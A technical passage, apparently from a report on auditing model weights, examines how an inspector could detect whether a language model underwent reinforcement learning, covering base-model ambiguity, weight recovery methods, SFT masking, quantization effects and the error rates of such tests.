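Other pretraining methods also use rewards. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of a text instead of the next token. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) studies RL in what it calls "pre-train space". *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) defines a family of pretraining objectives that scale the reward for the correct token and suppress wrong tokens according to their rank. Ordinary next-token training is a special case, so there is no natural boundary within the family between supervised pretraining and training with rewards.

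RL can also work very early in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL on intermediate checkpoints. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs from such early checkpoints didn't improve. If a developer ran RL at that point and then resumed pretraining, the later updates would probably hide the RL update. The peak pretraining learning rate was $4\times10^{-4}$, 400 times the rate in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. An inspector would need checkpoints from within pretraining to find such an RL stage, and a promise to use no RL would have to cover pretraining explicitly.

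### What "base" can mean

Researchers also use the word "base" loosely. The "base model" in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) label Qwen3-8B "Base", although Alibaba had already post-trained it. They also show that earlier training can barely change a starting checkpoint's scores and still affect the results of later RL. On-policy distillation from an RL-trained teacher raised their student's average only from 36.5 to 37.0, but after the same RL stage, the distilled student scored 59.2 and the undistilled one 51.9.

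When the declared base is later than the true starting point, the weight difference omits every training stage between the two. If the declared base comes after the RL stage, the inspector will find no RL update.

A base model can learn to check its work and backtrack in the last stage of base training, often called mid-training, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that the model has had RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the field, says this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens with extra mathematics, science and code, and prepares the model for RL by instilling habits such as verification and backtracking. It cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same GRPO recipe greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed on Llama, and attributes the difference to mid-training, which included much more reasoning for Qwen.

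The base model's pretraining also affects how much RL appears to improve it. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL helped most when pretraining had included a little difficult material, raising pass@128 on still harder problems by more than 22 points. RL added little when pretraining had already covered many moderately difficult tasks. An inspector who looked for RL by measuring the improvement from base to final model would therefore be most likely to miss it when the base was well prepared.

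Whether RL narrows a model's output may depend on the training that came before it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They conclude that SFT, not RL, limits the variety of a model's solutions. But the models in Yue and colleagues' study, also trained by RL alone, fell behind their bases only after tens or hundreds of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, so their models might still have fallen behind with more. Qwen's mid-training could also have had an effect like SFT's.

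### One checkpoint and no base

With one checkpoint and no base, an inspector has a single equation, $W_{\mathrm{final}}=W_{\mathrm{base}}+\Delta W$, with two unknowns. The spectrum of $W_{\mathrm{final}}$ is little help, because RL shifted the singular values by only about one part in 100,000 in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and the inspector doesn't know what they were before. The inspector can still use the checkpoint to learn what the model does and which public family it comes from, and may then find a base to subtract.

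Several descendants of one missing checkpoint offer more. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, reconstruct the checkpoint from models fine-tuned with LoRA, whose update to each matrix has a low rank $r$. Given $n$ descendants $W'_i$, their method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for one shared matrix $W$ and a separate low-rank update $M_i$ for each descendant:

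$$\min_{W,\,M_1,\dots,M_n}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|W'_i-(W+M_i)\right\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{rank}(M_i)\le r.$$

The method first estimates $W$ as the average of the descendants. It subtracts this estimate from each descendant and keeps the $r$ strongest terms of the result as that descendant's update. It then subtracts each update from its descendant, averages the results to get a better estimate of $W$, and repeats. Two descendants aren't enough, because there are infinitely many ways to split their difference into two low-rank parts.

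The inspector can usually work out the ranks of the updates by comparing descendants with each other. The rank of the difference between two descendants is at most the sum of their updates' ranks, and usually equals it. If the pairwise differences among three descendants have ranks 24, 40 and 48, and each rank is the sum of two updates' ranks, the updates have ranks 8, 16 and 32.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered the weights of Mistral-7B from versions fine-tuned with LoRA and DPO, and the recovered model produced nearly the same text as the original. The calculation takes under five minutes on a cluster of desktop GPUs. Their benchmark also covers SFT and image models, but not RL.

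The method relies on low-rank updates, so it doesn't directly apply when developers train every weight. For RL-trained models stored in bf16, a majority vote on each weight's value across several models might recover the base instead. Suppose five RL runs start from the same missing checkpoint, and each leaves a random 80% of the stored weights unchanged. For 94% of the weights, at least three of the five models would still have the original value. The real share would be lower because different RL runs tend to change the same weights.

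Both approaches recover only the last checkpoint that the descendants have in common. If a developer ran RL first and then made five specialized versions of the result, the inspector would recover the post-RL model. Subtracting its weights from a descendant's would hide the RL stage, just as a misdeclared base does.

### Dense training after sparse training

Later SFT can hide an RL update even when the inspector has the true base model. The table shows how ten weights change during RL and then SFT, measured in steps between neighbouring bf16 values.

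| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| SFT | +4 | −3 | +2 | −5 | 0 | +3 | +6 | −2 | −4 | +1 | 10% |
| Total | +4 | −3 | +3 | −5 | 0 | +3 | +5 | −2 | −4 | +1 | 10% |

The total has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the SFT row, so it looks like an ordinary SFT update. SFT alone could have produced it, and so could SFT followed by RL, since the order of addition doesn't matter. If the inspector has the checkpoint from between the two stages, subtracting the base from it gives the RL row exactly.

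In real models, the imbalance can be much larger. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports an SFT update nearly 250 times as long as an RL update. If the two are orthogonal, RL accounts for only 0.0016% of the squared length of their sum.

Tülu 3 shows the effect in a released model, although it had SFT before RL. Chen and colleagues used their subspace alignment score to compare Llama 3.1 with the Tülu 3 checkpoints from after SFT, DPO and RL, and got 0.783, 0.783 and 0.787. Adding slight random noise to the DPO model changed its score by 0.003, almost as much as the whole RL stage did. An inspector with only Llama 3.1 and one of these checkpoints couldn't tell from the score whether the checkpoint had been through RL.

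SFT after RL can also remove what RL taught. Yuan and colleagues call this "SFT forgets RL" and suggest that it happens because SFT makes much larger updates, and that the effect might reverse if RL made the larger updates. Their recipe alternates between RL and SFT and, during each SFT phase, freezes the parameters that RL has changed most. If the same matrices stayed frozen in every SFT phase, they would contain only RL updates, and an inspector might notice that a much smaller share of their weights had changed than in the other matrices. Under ordinary SFT, every matrix would contain both kinds of update.

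An intermediate checkpoint helps only if it is genuine. An inspector with the developer's data and code could check whether it is by rerunning the later stage of training, as outsiders did for OLMo 2.

### Storage precision and adapters

Someone who counts unchanged weights to detect RL may miss it if the model was released in 32-bit format, or mistake SFT for RL if the number format is coarse.

A simple 4-bit format might have 15 evenly spaced values from −0.06 to 0.06, which puts neighbouring values 0.0086 apart, about 70 times the spacing of bf16 values near 0.02. The 400 steps of fast SFT that changed about 88% of bf16 values near 0.02 in the earlier noise calculation would change only about 4% of values in this format. The SFT update would then look even sparser than most RL updates.

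That figure applies only if both files use the same 4-bit values. If the inspector compares a 4-bit model with a bf16 base, the conversion alone will make nearly every weight differ. Converting the base by the same procedure would avoid this second error but not the first.

Quantization distorts Chen and colleagues' alignment score in the opposite direction, as described earlier, so the same 4-bit file could appear almost untrained by one measure and heavily trained by another.

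A LoRA adapter is easy to examine if the developer releases it separately, because the inspector then has the update and doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights.

Merging an adapter into a bf16 model can hide the adapter's low rank. Suppose the update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has rank one and a singular value of 0.1. It moves a typical weight by $2.4\times10^{-5}$, less than the $6\times10^{-5}$ needed to change a stored value near 0.02. Only changes to smaller weights and a few unusually large changes survive rounding. The difference between the base and merged weights is then sparse and probably has full rank. This happens whether SFT or RL produced the adapter, so a merged SFT adapter could be mistaken for RL training. The lost changes would also make it harder to recover a missing base from several merged models.

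### Reinforcement learning at unusual settings

A very short RL run may leave too little change to measure. In 40 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight can move by only about $4\times10^{-5}$, even if every step moves it in the same direction, so no stored value near 0.02 would change. A very long run can change as many weights as SFT does, as the noise calculation for 100,000 steps showed.

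A developer can also combine RL and SFT so that no checkpoint separates them. Bansal and colleagues tested a recipe that averages the RL and SFT gradients at every step. It gave the best pass@32 among the recipes that used one example solution per problem, so developers might adopt it for its performance. Its weight update would probably resemble that of SFT if the SFT gradients were larger or more consistent. Even with checkpoints from every step, the inspector would need the training code or logs to learn that a reward was involved.

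### How often a test would be wrong

None of the studies described here trains a classifier to separate RL checkpoints from others and tests it on base models it hasn't seen. Chen and colleagues' comparison of PPO, DPO and reward-ranked fine-tuning comes closest, but it has too few models to give an error rate.

Zhu and colleagues' survey of fifteen models allows a rough estimate of how often a test based on the share of weights left unchanged makes errors. For each family of models, the test sets a cut-off halfway between the highest SFT share and the lowest RL share in the other families, then classifies the models in the family left out. When that family is DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and the five RL models trained from it, the cut-off is 40.3%. Both ProRL models fall below it, so the test mistakes them for SFT models. It makes no errors on the other families, although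 the UniReason SFT model is less than one percentage point from the cut-off.

The test detects ten of twelve RL models and wrongly flags none of the three SFT models. With only three SFT models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. All fifteen models descend from Qwen models, so these results give little evidence of how well the test works on other developers' bases.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which models count as negatives. The test would flag all seven of Shen and colleagues' models trained by on-policy distillation. Counting them as negatives raises the false alarms from none of three to seven of ten.

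Even a much better test could be wrong about most of the models it flags. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose a test detects 95% of RL-trained models, wrongly flags 20% of the others, and is applied to a group in which one model in ten is RL-trained. Then

$$P(\text{RL}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{0.95\times0.10}{0.95\times0.10+0.20\times0.90}\approx0.35.$$

Among 1,000 such models, the test would flag 95 that had RL and 180 that didn't. A negative result would be more informative, since only 5 of the 725 unflagged models would be RL-trained. If 80% of the models were RL-trained, 95% of the flagged models would have had RL, but so would one in five of the unflagged ones.

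Most modern chat models have probably had some RL, but an inspector is more likely to examine models whose developers say they were trained without it. The base rate is then the share of such statements that are false, which nobody knows. The 95% detection rate might not apply either, because a developer who breaks a promise not to use RL has a reason to make it harder to detect.

For 90% of the models flagged in the first example to have been trained with RL, the test could wrongly flag at most about 1.2% of models trained without it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would require testing about 254 independent models trained without RL and getting no false alarms.

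### Several signs with one cause

An inspector combining several weak tests can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent. Unchanged weights, a stable spectrum and similar activations all depend partly on the learning rate, so they are not independent.

Suppose that 95% of RL runs and 20% of other runs use a low learning rate. Each of three signs appears in 90% of low-rate runs and 10% of high-rate runs, whatever the training method. One model in ten is RL-trained, as before. These figures are also invented.

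| Signs present | Chance of RL if the inspector treats the signs as independent | Actual chance of RL |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | 27% |
| Two | 55% | 33% |
| Three | 80% | 34% |

The second and third signs add little because they mostly confirm that the learning rate was low. No number of such signs can raise the chance above 35%, the value for a model known to have had a low learning rate. If the inspector already knew the learning rate from training logs, the three signs would add nothing.
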